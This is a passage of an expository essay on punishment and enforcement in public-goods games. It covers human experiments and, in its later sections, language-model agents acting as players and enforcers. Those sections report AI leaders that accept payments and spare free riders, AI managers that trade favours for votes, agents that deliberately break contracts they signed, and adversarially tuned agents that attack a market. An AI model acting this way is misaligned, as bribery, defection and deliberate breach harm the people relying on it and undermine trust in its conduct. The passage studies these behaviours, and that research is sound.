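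A group could instead let its enforcer keep the fines. That gives the enforcer a reason to look for offenders, but also a reason to want offences. Suppose the enforcer in the four-player game also sets the fine. A fine of 13 tokens for withholding everything makes selfish players contribute, so the enforcer earns nothing. If the fine is 11, all four players withhold their tokens and pay it. The enforcer then collects 44 tokens a round and each player is left with 9, less than half of what they would have with no enforcer. Hobbes called such a fine the price of a crime, and the enforcer profits by keeping it low enough that people will pay. A fixed salary removes that temptation, but the enforcer receives it even for doing nothing.

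In *Sanctioning Regimes and Chief Quality*, Beekman, Nillesen and Voors (2018) had village leaders in Liberia act as outside punishers in a public goods game. Some leaders received a flat fee, and others kept the tokens they took from players. In another version, a randomly chosen villager did the punishing. People contributed more under their real leader than under a random villager or with no punisher.

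Raihani and Bshary cite this experiment as evidence that punishment by leaders promoted cooperation only when the leaders were paid a flat fee. The paper's abstract does not report that result. It reports that leaders whom villagers considered corrupt were less effective, especially when they gained nothing by punishing, as under a flat fee. Beekman and colleagues infer that such leaders make little effort for the common good unless they also profit from it. A flat fee may therefore work well only with an honest leader, which makes it a poor substitute for choosing one.

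Profit can also make a punishment less informative. Raihani and Bshary describe an experiment by Erte Xiao in which one player could deceive a second, who could punish the first. Bystanders were less likely to conclude that a punished player had cheated when the punisher gained by punishing. If people suspect that an official fines them for money, they learn little from a fine about whether their neighbours obey the rules, and the fine does less to reassure those who would cooperate if others did.

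Yet officials in Törbel and guards in Castellón kept part of the fines, and their communities lasted for centuries. They had less room for abuse than the enforcer in the example above because they did not set the fines and worked among people who could complain about them. Letting an enforcer keep income from fines is safer when somebody else sets the amount and checks the cases.

Bad leaders also appear to do harm outside the bribery game. UNU-MERIT, a research institute in Maastricht, reports that villagers with a corrupt local leader contributed about 20% less to a public good than the average villager, and invested about 29% less in a private venture. Nobody taxed them in the experiment, so they may have been acting on habits learned under that leader. In the experiment reported in *Leader Punishment and Cooperation in Groups* (Kosfeld and Rustagi, 2015), leaders of forest-user groups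 in Ethiopia could punish players in a social dilemma. Groups whose leaders promoted equality and efficiency had healthier forests, while those whose leaders punished indiscriminately did relatively badly. Leaders in these places were not chosen at random, so troubled communities may also have produced worse leaders.

### A cheap duty that supports a costly one

People must keep an enforcer honest without another enforcer above them to make them do it. Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues argue in *The social leverage effect* (2024) that this duty can be far easier to sustain than the one it supports. Their example is the Japanese mountain villages that Ostrom described, where a villager gained a great deal by taking too much from the forest and the neighbours would seldom notice. The guards were easier to watch. Concern for reputation could therefore be too weak to protect the forest directly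 but strong enough to keep the guards honest, who then protected the forest.

Players in the model have two kinds of duty. Sometimes another person takes a risk by trusting a player, who can either give up some of their payoff to repay that trust or cheat. At other times, the player can contribute to an institution that looks for cheats and fines them. Contributors get nothing directly from the institution, but people sometimes see a player's last action, and they refuse to trust anyone they saw cheat or fail to contribute.

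Let *c* be the cost of a duty, *p* the chance that others see whether a player does it, *q* the chance that the player will next be in a position where someone might trust them, and *r* the value of being trusted. In the case most favourable to cooperation, a player does the duty if

δ ≥ *c* / (*p* × *q* × *r*)

where δ is again the weight the player puts on the next round. Suppose repaying trust costs 0.3, others see it a quarter of the time, *q* is 0.5 and *r* is 2. The required δ is 1.2. Since nobody values the next round more than the present one, everybody cheats and nobody trusts.

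Now suppose there is an institution to which a contribution costs only 0.1, and others see three-quarters of the contributions. If 80% of players contribute and the institution turns each unit it receives into three units of enforcement, it can fine cheats 0.12 and raise the chance that others see them from 25% to 65%. The fine reduces the value of being trusted to 1.88 for someone who would cheat.

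| Duty | Extra cost compared with shirking | Chance that others see it | Required δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repay trust, without the institution | 0.30 | 25% | 1.20 (impossible) |
| Contribute to the institution | 0.10 | 75% | 0.14 |
| Repay trust, with the institution | 0.18 | 65% | 0.29 |

Even fairly impatient people will contribute, and their contributions make it worthwhile for most of them to repay trust. This effect depends on how well the institution works and how many players contribute. If the institution produced only a third of a unit of enforcement from each unit it received, the δ needed to repay trust would be 0.98, and hardly anyone would be patient enough. If it were efficient but only 20% of players contributed, the δ needed would be 0.78.

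The argument is weakest when behaviour is hard to observe. In the illustration, no player who discounted the future would contribute if others saw only one contribution in ten. Bribery is usually secret, and refusing a large bribe means giving up a lot of money. Lie-Panis and colleagues count resistance to corruption among the duties that support an institution, but players in their model can only contribute or not contribute. The possibility that someone might use the institution for private gain is left to further research. The model is therefore more convincing as an explanation of how people could come to pay for an enforcer than as an answer to Locke.

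Lie-Panis and colleagues cite a comparison of 23 societies in which institutions were better where people were more honest even when nobody could check on them. Their model predicts this correlation, but people may also become more honest by living under good institutions.

### When specialists should do the punishing

A community can respond to an offence by cooperating less, or it can leave the response to specialists such as police and judges. *Sustaining Cooperation*, by Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky, compares the two in a model that first appeared in 2015 and was published in a journal in 2020. The specialists in the model are no more public-spirited than anyone else, and need a reason to take on the burden of punishing.

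If specialists can punish effectively enough, the best arrangement is for them to punish an offender once while everyone else goes on cooperating. The community withdraws its cooperation only when the enforcers fail in their duty. Enforcers punish because they benefit from future cooperation, so if the community also withdrew cooperation after every ordinary offence, they would have less to lose by neglecting their work.

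Suppose each member of the four-player game pays an enforcer 2 tokens a round and stops for good if the enforcer fails to punish. The future payments are worth 8 × δ/(1 − δ) tokens to the enforcer, or 12 if δ is 0.6, so the enforcer will spend up to 12 tokens to punish an offender. If members also permanently halved their payments after the offence, the enforcer would spend at most 6.

The same calculation gives the largest bribe that an enforcer will refuse. A free rider would pay almost 12 tokens to escape a fine. If members always discover a bribe and dismiss the enforcer, a salary of 8 tokens is just enough to make the enforcer refuse. If they discover only one bribe in four, an enforcer on that salary who accepts a bribe expects to lose 3 tokens from dismissal. The salary would then have to be four times as high, at 32 tokens, which is two-thirds of the 48 that full cooperation is worth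 to the group.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that when specialists are ineffective, the community should respond to ordinary offences itself. They predict that societies with better means of enforcement will rely on specialists and others on community enforcement. The result also holds in several versions of the model where people do not see everything others do. Dixit's model explains the need for an outside enforcer by the limited reach of gossip, while Acemoglu and Wolitzky's also covers what the enforcer can do and why he would do it.

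Valencia's irrigators fit the pattern reasonably well, since they fined water thieves but could dismiss an unfair syndic. Leaders in the bribery game faced no such check, because they held power for one round whatever they did. More powerful leaders did more damage in that game, but this is compatible with the case for specialists, because the group had no way to hold them to account.

### Civic engagement

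Someone has to find out what an enforcer is doing before the community can respond. *Civic Engagement as a Second-Order Public Good* (Kamei, Putterman and Tyran, 2019) points out that following the news, signing petitions and voting take time, and that one citizen in a large country has almost no influence on the result. A selfish citizen would leave these tasks to others, which is another form of second-order free riding.

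They tested how serious this problem is on 480 students at Brown University, in groups of 24. In each of 15 rounds, the students first had 40 seconds to solve simple puzzles. They could choose a "private" puzzle about a consumer, which earned them money, or a "civic" one about a politician, which earned no money but could raise the chance that the group would have a system of fines. If ten or fewer civic puzzles were solved, there was no chance of fines. Each additional one raised the probability by one thirtieth, so 40 made fines certain.

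The students then divided 20 tokens between private business and the public sector. The group did best if everyone gave the public sector 8 tokens, which earned each student 258 points. If nobody gave anything, each earned 100. When the system was in place, it deducted 18 points for each token a student fell short of 8, enough to make a selfish student give all 8.

Solving one more civic puzzle therefore raised a student's own expected earnings by at most 5.3 points and the group's by about 126. A private puzzle earned the student 10 points in some sessions and 22 in others, so a selfish student would never have solved a civic one. In half the sessions, students also belonged to circles of six. Members of a circle saw how many civic puzzles each had solved and rated one another from 1 to 5.

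| Points given up for each civic puzzle | Ratings by other students | Civic puzzles solved per round | Rounds with fines | Public contributions, as a share of the best amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | yes | 28.8 | 61% | 65% |
| 10 | no | 25.9 | 43% | 49% |
| 22 | yes | 20.4 | 40% | 46% |
| 22 | no | 17.0 | 24% | 34% |

When the fines were in place, 85% of students gave exactly 8 tokens. Without them, contributions fell to about 13% of the best amount. The number of civic puzzles solved did not decline over the 15 rounds, although voluntary contributions in such games nearly always do. Kamei and colleagues attribute this to a "leverage effect". If everyone gave up two private puzzles worth 10 points each, they would lose 20 points and gain 158. Many students seem to have compared these totals instead of asking whether their own next civic puzzle would earn back the points they gave up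 to solve it.

The ratings also helped, especially in securing the fines. Their role resembles that of reputation in the model of Lie-Panis and colleagues, although here a good rating brought no money. The instructions may also have encouraged civic behaviour, since they compared the puzzles to voting and other duties of citizenship.

The experiment is better evidence that citizens will do small tasks to create an enforcer than that they will control one. A computer imposed the fines by a fixed rule and could not take a bribe, so the students never had to recognise a corrupt official, agree on how to respond or face retaliation. Kamei and colleagues say that civic engagement is what makes a state accountable, but their experiment had no official to hold accountable.

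### Is the second-order problem gone?

In the two models, people at the last level of enforcement need no further enforcer, because enforcing is in their own interest. Someone who refuses to trust a known cheat avoids a likely loss and punishes the cheat without any extra sacrifice. In theory, the second-order problem disappears if people are patient enough and know enough about one another. It returns when those conditions fail, commonly because corruption is concealed.

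The experiment on civic engagement reduced the problem but did not remove it. If there were no fines, a student who withheld 8 tokens while everyone else gave 8 gained 121 points. Skipping two civic puzzles at the lower price gained a student less than 10 points. Many students who would have given in to the larger temptation resisted the smaller one, but their groups still went without fines in 39% of rounds under the best conditions.

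This reduction depends on civic duties remaining a small burden, and an enforcer with enough power can increase that burden. When the price of a civic puzzle rose from 10 points to 22 in the sessions without ratings, the share of rounds with fines fell from 43% to 24%. A ruler who jails journalists or dismisses critics increases the burden much further, using the same power to punish that citizens needed to deter free riders.

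## Peer and central enforcement among AI agents, from 2022

Since 2022, researchers have replaced the human players in social dilemma experiments with AI agents, and some have given one agent sole power to punish. Their experiments test whether threats that restrain people also restrain AI agents, and how an AI enforcer uses its power. Unlike the computer programs that imposed fines in several of the experiments with human players, an AI agent that chooses whom to fine could neglect its work or take bribes.

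### Learning a norm from public sanctions

The first of these agents learned by trial and error, coming to repeat actions that had brought them numerical rewards. They started without any rules, so they had to learn both to comply and to punish.

Raphael Köster and colleagues (2022) had AI agents gather berries in a simulated landscape. One kind of berry was poisonous, but the harm came so long after eating it that agents had trouble connecting the two. In some versions, the poisonous berry was also taboo. The game marked any agent that ate it and rewarded other agents for punishing a marked agent. The punishment came much sooner than the poison's effects, and agents learned to avoid the berry better with the taboo than without it.

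A second taboo, on a harmless berry, raised the group's earnings further. It gave agents more offences to practise punishing, so they learned to punish sooner, and they learned to comply once others were punishing reliably. But the game rewarded agents for punishing, so the experiment shows how agents learn to enforce a rule when enforcement benefits them. It does not address the second-order problem of who would punish at a loss.

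Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues (2023) let every agent see all the punishments in its group. Each agent used them to train a classifier that predicts whether the group will disapprove of an action, and received an internal reward for punishing in line with the prediction. If early punishments fall mostly on free riders, the classifiers learn to predict disapproval of free riding, so more agents punish it and the pattern grows stronger. An agent can thus learn a norm from punishments imposed on others. The norm doesn't have to be useful for this process to work, so a group could also settle on a pointless rule.

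### Peer punishment between language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have learned from a vast amount of human writing before they play. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave groups of seven copies of a model the choice that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach had given people. In each of 15 rounds, each agent joined either a group with sanctions or one without, and contributed up to 20 tokens. Members of the group with sanctions could then pay one token to give another member one token or to take three away. The experiment compared traditional models with reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

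| Player | Type | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the earlier experiment | human | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | traditional | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | traditional | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | traditional | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | traditional | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
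| o3-mini, high effort | reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | reasoning | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | reasoning | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Every traditional model contributed more than every reasoning model. In its reasoning, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff in a group where nobody could punish it.

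The traditional models' success provides little evidence about punishment, because their agents never gave five tokens or fewer, which left hardly any free riding to deter, and they used rewards far more than fines. Punishment could also be wasteful. The high-effort version of o3-mini earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished, though the 37-token result comes from a single run.

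The gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models did not last. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in social dilemmas played only once. Models of both types nearly always defected, except GPT-4o, the oldest. The instructions may explain part of the change, because Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues set no goal.

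#### Punishment that did not raise contributions

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran the four-player game over ten rounds with six sizes of one model, Qwen 2.5. In people, the option to punish raises contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens. In these agents it slightly lowered them:

| Size of model, in billions of parameters | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Change | Extra punishment received for each token contributed |
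|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

At three of the sizes, agents that gave more received clearly more punishment, which made contributing even less profitable. Revenge does not explain this, because the punishment an agent received in one round barely predicted how much it punished in the next. At two of those sizes, agents were already punishing high contributors in the first round, before anyone had been fined.

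Poorly targeted punishment cannot fully explain the fall in contributions either. The 3-billion-parameter model punished high and low contributors about equally, and its contributions fell the most. But the largest model's contributions also fell a little, even though it targeted low contributors, as people usually do.

Teo's other results suggest that a further reason may be that the models hardly adjusted to what happened during a game. Without punishment, human contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens a round, while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. The largest model almost always gave its usual amount, even when its instructions identified the last round. A fine cannot deter a player that does not change its behaviour in response. But these models are much smaller and older than the leading models of 2026, so the result may not apply to those.

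When agents write their own rules, they may not propose peer punishment. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed rules for their group in 30 runs across three environments. They never suggested that members should give up some of their own resources to punish one another. For every penalty they proposed, the simulation software or an overseer would administer it. Agents may have favoured central enforcement partly because, in a simulation, it can work without any member giving up anything.

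### Managers with the power to punish

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, added a manager to a public goods game with five agents, 20 tokens each and a marginal per capita return (MPCR) of 0.32. Only the manager saw each agent's contribution. Each round it could spend up to ten of its own tokens on fines and ten on rewards, and each token spent took three from a worker or gave it three. A worker gains 13.6 tokens by withholding everything, so the manager can deter it by spending five tokens to fine it 15. The manager could therefore deter two free riders at once, but not all four workers.

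In groups made up only of the model Grok 3, agents contributed something in 16% of decisions without a manager and 100% with one. Most of this increase came from talking, which the agents could do only when they had a manager. In a separate comparison without a manager, talking alone raised Grok 3's share from 4.5% to 95%. Another model, Qwen Plus, never contributed when it could not talk. It contributed in 62% of decisions when it could talk, and in 56% to 76% when it also had a manager.

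Groups that mixed five different models give a clearer test because their agents could talk with or without an elected manager. With a manager, agents contributed in 99% to 100% of decisions. Without one, the rate fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the five mixtures that included Qwen, but by only half a point in the mixture that didn't. Four copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept one Qwen agent cooperating without a manager. When a group contained both Qwen and Grok, however, those two drifted towards contributing nothing. The manager was most useful where several agents were inclined to free ride. Each setup had only five trials, so small differences mean little.

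Elections had helped the Ugandan farmers cooperate, but among these agents permanent managers secured the most cooperation, followed by elected managers and then rotating ones. Agents voted every five rounds, but groups of identical models kept their first elected manager in all 27 later votes, and mixed groups replaced theirs in only 4 of 48. Opponents split their votes among several challengers, so the manager in office could win without a majority.

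A salary made the manager's job more attractive but no less secure. When the manager earned five extra tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok agents began privately offering favours for votes. Claude and Qwen agents had done so even without a salary, and GPT-4o agents never did. Voters and managers kept only 18% of the bargains that Seyedin and colleagues could trace. These groups paid their managers but seldom dismissed them, so the threat of losing future pay, which keeps enforcers honest in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, was weak.

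### Leaders who can take payments

Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, adapted the human bribery game to language models. They ran 4,320 games, each with five players, 15 rounds and the same leader throughout. Every player received ten points a round, and the marginal per capita return (MPCR) was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The leader could fine the other members at no cost to itself. The limit on fines was three times as high in some games as in others.

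All the agents in a game were copies of either OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna or Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Every agent had instructions to maximise its own earnings. Some leaders also had to maximise the group's earnings, and some of these had to put the group first if the two aims conflicted.

In some games, members could send points to one another and offer points to the leader, with a short note attached. Unlike the leader in the human game, an AI leader could accept a payment and still fine the member who made it, so any leniency was its own choice.

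#### What a payment bought

GPT-5.6 Luna leaders fined free riders much less if they had offered a payment:

| Leader's instructions | Average fine for a free rider who offered nothing | Average fine for a free rider who offered a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Own earnings only | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Own and group earnings | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Group earnings first | 2.3 | 0.7 |

A member who withholds all ten points gains 7, 5 or 3 points, depending on the MPCR. The average fine of 7.7 points is more than any of these gains. Paying one point and then being fined the average 1.8 costs 2.8 points, which is less than any of them. At these averages, a small payment therefore made free riding profitable. The averages combine games with different returns and limits on fines, so the calculation will not fit every game.

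The leaders with a duty to the group gave less weight to payments in absolute terms, but their fines were too small to deter even free riders who offered nothing. Small fines make some sense for a leader who counts every member's earnings, since each fine reduces the group's total. A selfish leader loses nothing by fining others and gains when they contribute.

When a Luna agent had free ridden, offered the leader a payment and escaped a fine, it did the same in the next round at least three-quarters of the time. When the leader refused the offer, the member's next contribution rose by 1.2 to 2.9 points on average.

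A group would earn 50 points a round if nobody contributed and 125 if everyone contributed everything, averaged over the three returns. Under selfish Luna leaders, groups earned 92.5 points without payments and 84.7 with them, or 57% and 46% of the possible gain. Payments also significantly lowered earnings under Luna leaders with the other two instructions, but by a smaller amount.

Claude Haiku 5.5 members rarely offered payments, and leaders tended to impose heavier fines on those who did. Yet under selfish leaders, groups still earned 11.5% less when payments were possible. Members contributed 16% less and leaders imposed 26% more in fines. Baltaji and Varshney call this a failure of calibration, because payments did not win the leaders' favour but the fines did the group more harm than good. Haiku leaders who had to put the group first did worse still. Even without payments, members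 under them contributed only 2.1 points, compared with 6.2 under selfish leaders.

#### Why disclosure often lowered earnings

In half the games, all players saw a record of past contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's replies and fines. Baltaji and Varshney also tested groups in which one member followed a script, contributing nothing and offering the leader one point every round. The table shows how disclosure changed group earnings, with an asterisk for statistically significant changes:

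| Model and leader's instructions | All members choose freely | One scripted free rider pays the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Luna, own earnings only | −7.3%* | −15.2%* |
| Luna, own and group earnings | −1.5% | −12.4%* |
| Luna, group earnings first | −2.0% | −3.5% |
| Haiku, own earnings only | +3.7% | −4.5%* |
| Haiku, own and group earnings | +0.8% | −6.1%* |
| Haiku, group earnings first | +9.1%* | −8.6%* |

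Disclosure on its own did little harm, and in one case it helped. It lowered earnings mainly when it revealed a persistent free rider.

Part of the damage from such a free rider is simple arithmetic. If a member who used to give *c* points gives none, average earnings across the five players fall by

(MPCR − 1/5) × *c*

With an MPCR of 0.5 and a previous contribution of 5 points, the loss is 1.5 points per player. Any extra loss comes from fines and the other players' reactions. In groups with selfish Luna leaders and no disclosure, the scripted free rider reduced earnings by 14.8%, of which 2.3 percentage points were extra loss. With disclosure, it reduced earnings by 22.0%, of which 12.1 percentage points were extra loss. The extra loss was larger with disclosure for both models and all three instructions.

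Disclosing the record seems to have done harm in two ways. Luna members could see that paying the leader one point protected a free rider. With disclosure, those under selfish leaders halved their contributions and offered the leader about nine times as much as before, though from a very low level. Haiku members did not copy the payments, but under two of the three instructions they contributed less after seeing someone give nothing, even when the leader fined the offender. These reactions resemble those of human conditional cooperators. Fines could not change the scripted member's behavior, so they helped only if they influenced others.

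Members could also do little with what they learned. They could change their own payments and contributions, but they could not dismiss the leader, appeal against a fine or punish anyone themselves. Disclosure might work better in a group that can replace its leader, though the elections in Seyedin and colleagues' experiment show that a vote alone may not be enough. The record revealed everything at once, so it is unclear whether the members' conduct or the leader's did more damage. Every game had a leader who could punish, so the results do not show whether these groups would have done better with peer punishment or with no enforcer.

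### Telling models and institutions apart

If all the agents in a group are copies of one model, a bad result could come from the model or from the rules. Seyedin and colleagues separated the manager's influence from the workers' by placing a permanent manager of one model over four workers of another. Qwen workers contributed something in 91% to 95% of decisions, whether the manager was Claude, Grok or GPT-4o. Claude and Grok workers always contributed something, even under a Qwen manager. The manager had more effect on how much workers gave. Claude workers gave 10 of their 20 tokens under a Qwen manager, but almost all 20 under a Claude or Grok manager.

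How reliably a model contributed as a worker also did not predict how well it managed. GPT-4o contributed reliably but was not among the best elected managers, while groups under Grok did well even though Grok rarely contributed without a manager. A developer who chose an AI enforcer for its record of cooperation could therefore end up with a poor one.

In Baltaji and Varshney's games, whether payment led to leniency seems to depend on the model, since Luna leaders spared members who paid and Haiku leaders generally did not. A new model version or different instructions could change this. The extra loss under disclosure more likely reflects the rules, because it appeared in both models under every instruction, but two models are a narrow basis for a general claim about institutions.

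### Mediators and contracts as alternatives

Fines destroy part of what cooperation produces. Tewolde and colleagues tested arrangements that avoid this loss, using four social dilemmas and six models. In their prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other player earns nothing.

A mediator is a program to which players can delegate their decisions. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Two players who delegate then earn 2 each, while a player who refuses when the other delegates can earn at most 1. Delegating is never worse than deciding alone, and a player who delegates cannot be exploited.

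A contract can make a lone defector pay the cooperator. If the payment is 1.5, the defector keeps 1.5 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 each player earns when both cooperate. The cooperator receives 1.5, which is more than the 1 each player earns when both defect. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. The payment deters defection as a fine would, but it goes to the victim, so it does not reduce the players' total earnings.

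The agents proposed mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. Averaged over the four dilemmas, they achieved the following shares of the gain from full cooperation:

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners each round, with a long record of past play | 23% |
| New partners each round, with a short record | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 59% |
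| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

The mediator did less well mainly because two weaker models often failed to delegate. In a simulated population where more successful models gradually replaced less successful ones, repeated play, mediators and contracts all led to nearly full cooperation. Records of past play raised cooperation surprisingly little, although reputation often restrains people who change partners. Tewolde and colleagues did not test punishment, so these figures do not show that contracts work better than fines.

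*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested both peer and central enforcement in a simulated market. Eighteen copies of DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent could accept a trade and then keep its own goods. The study compared eight conditions, including costly sanctions by other traders and a court for complaints. A mediator that carried out both sides of a trade did best. Ng and Shen then added hostile agents and refined their instructions to maximize the damage. The most effective attack cut honest traders' earnings by 13.3%, but the market survived.

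Mediators and contracts still need a Leviathan to make agents honour them. In both experiments, the simulation software carried out the agreements and could not deviate from them. Agents in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) could break the contracts they signed in ordinary language, and often did, even when the terms were easy to meet. A preliminary analysis of their reasoning classed about 94% of customers' breaches and 56% of suppliers' breaches as deliberate.

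Locke's objection to Leviathan, that the sovereign may abuse its power, applies to any central enforcer that can cheat. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) found that a central host prevented crime in a simulated town of Grok agents only while the host was honest. However, they were comparing the host with a decentralised system of their own design.
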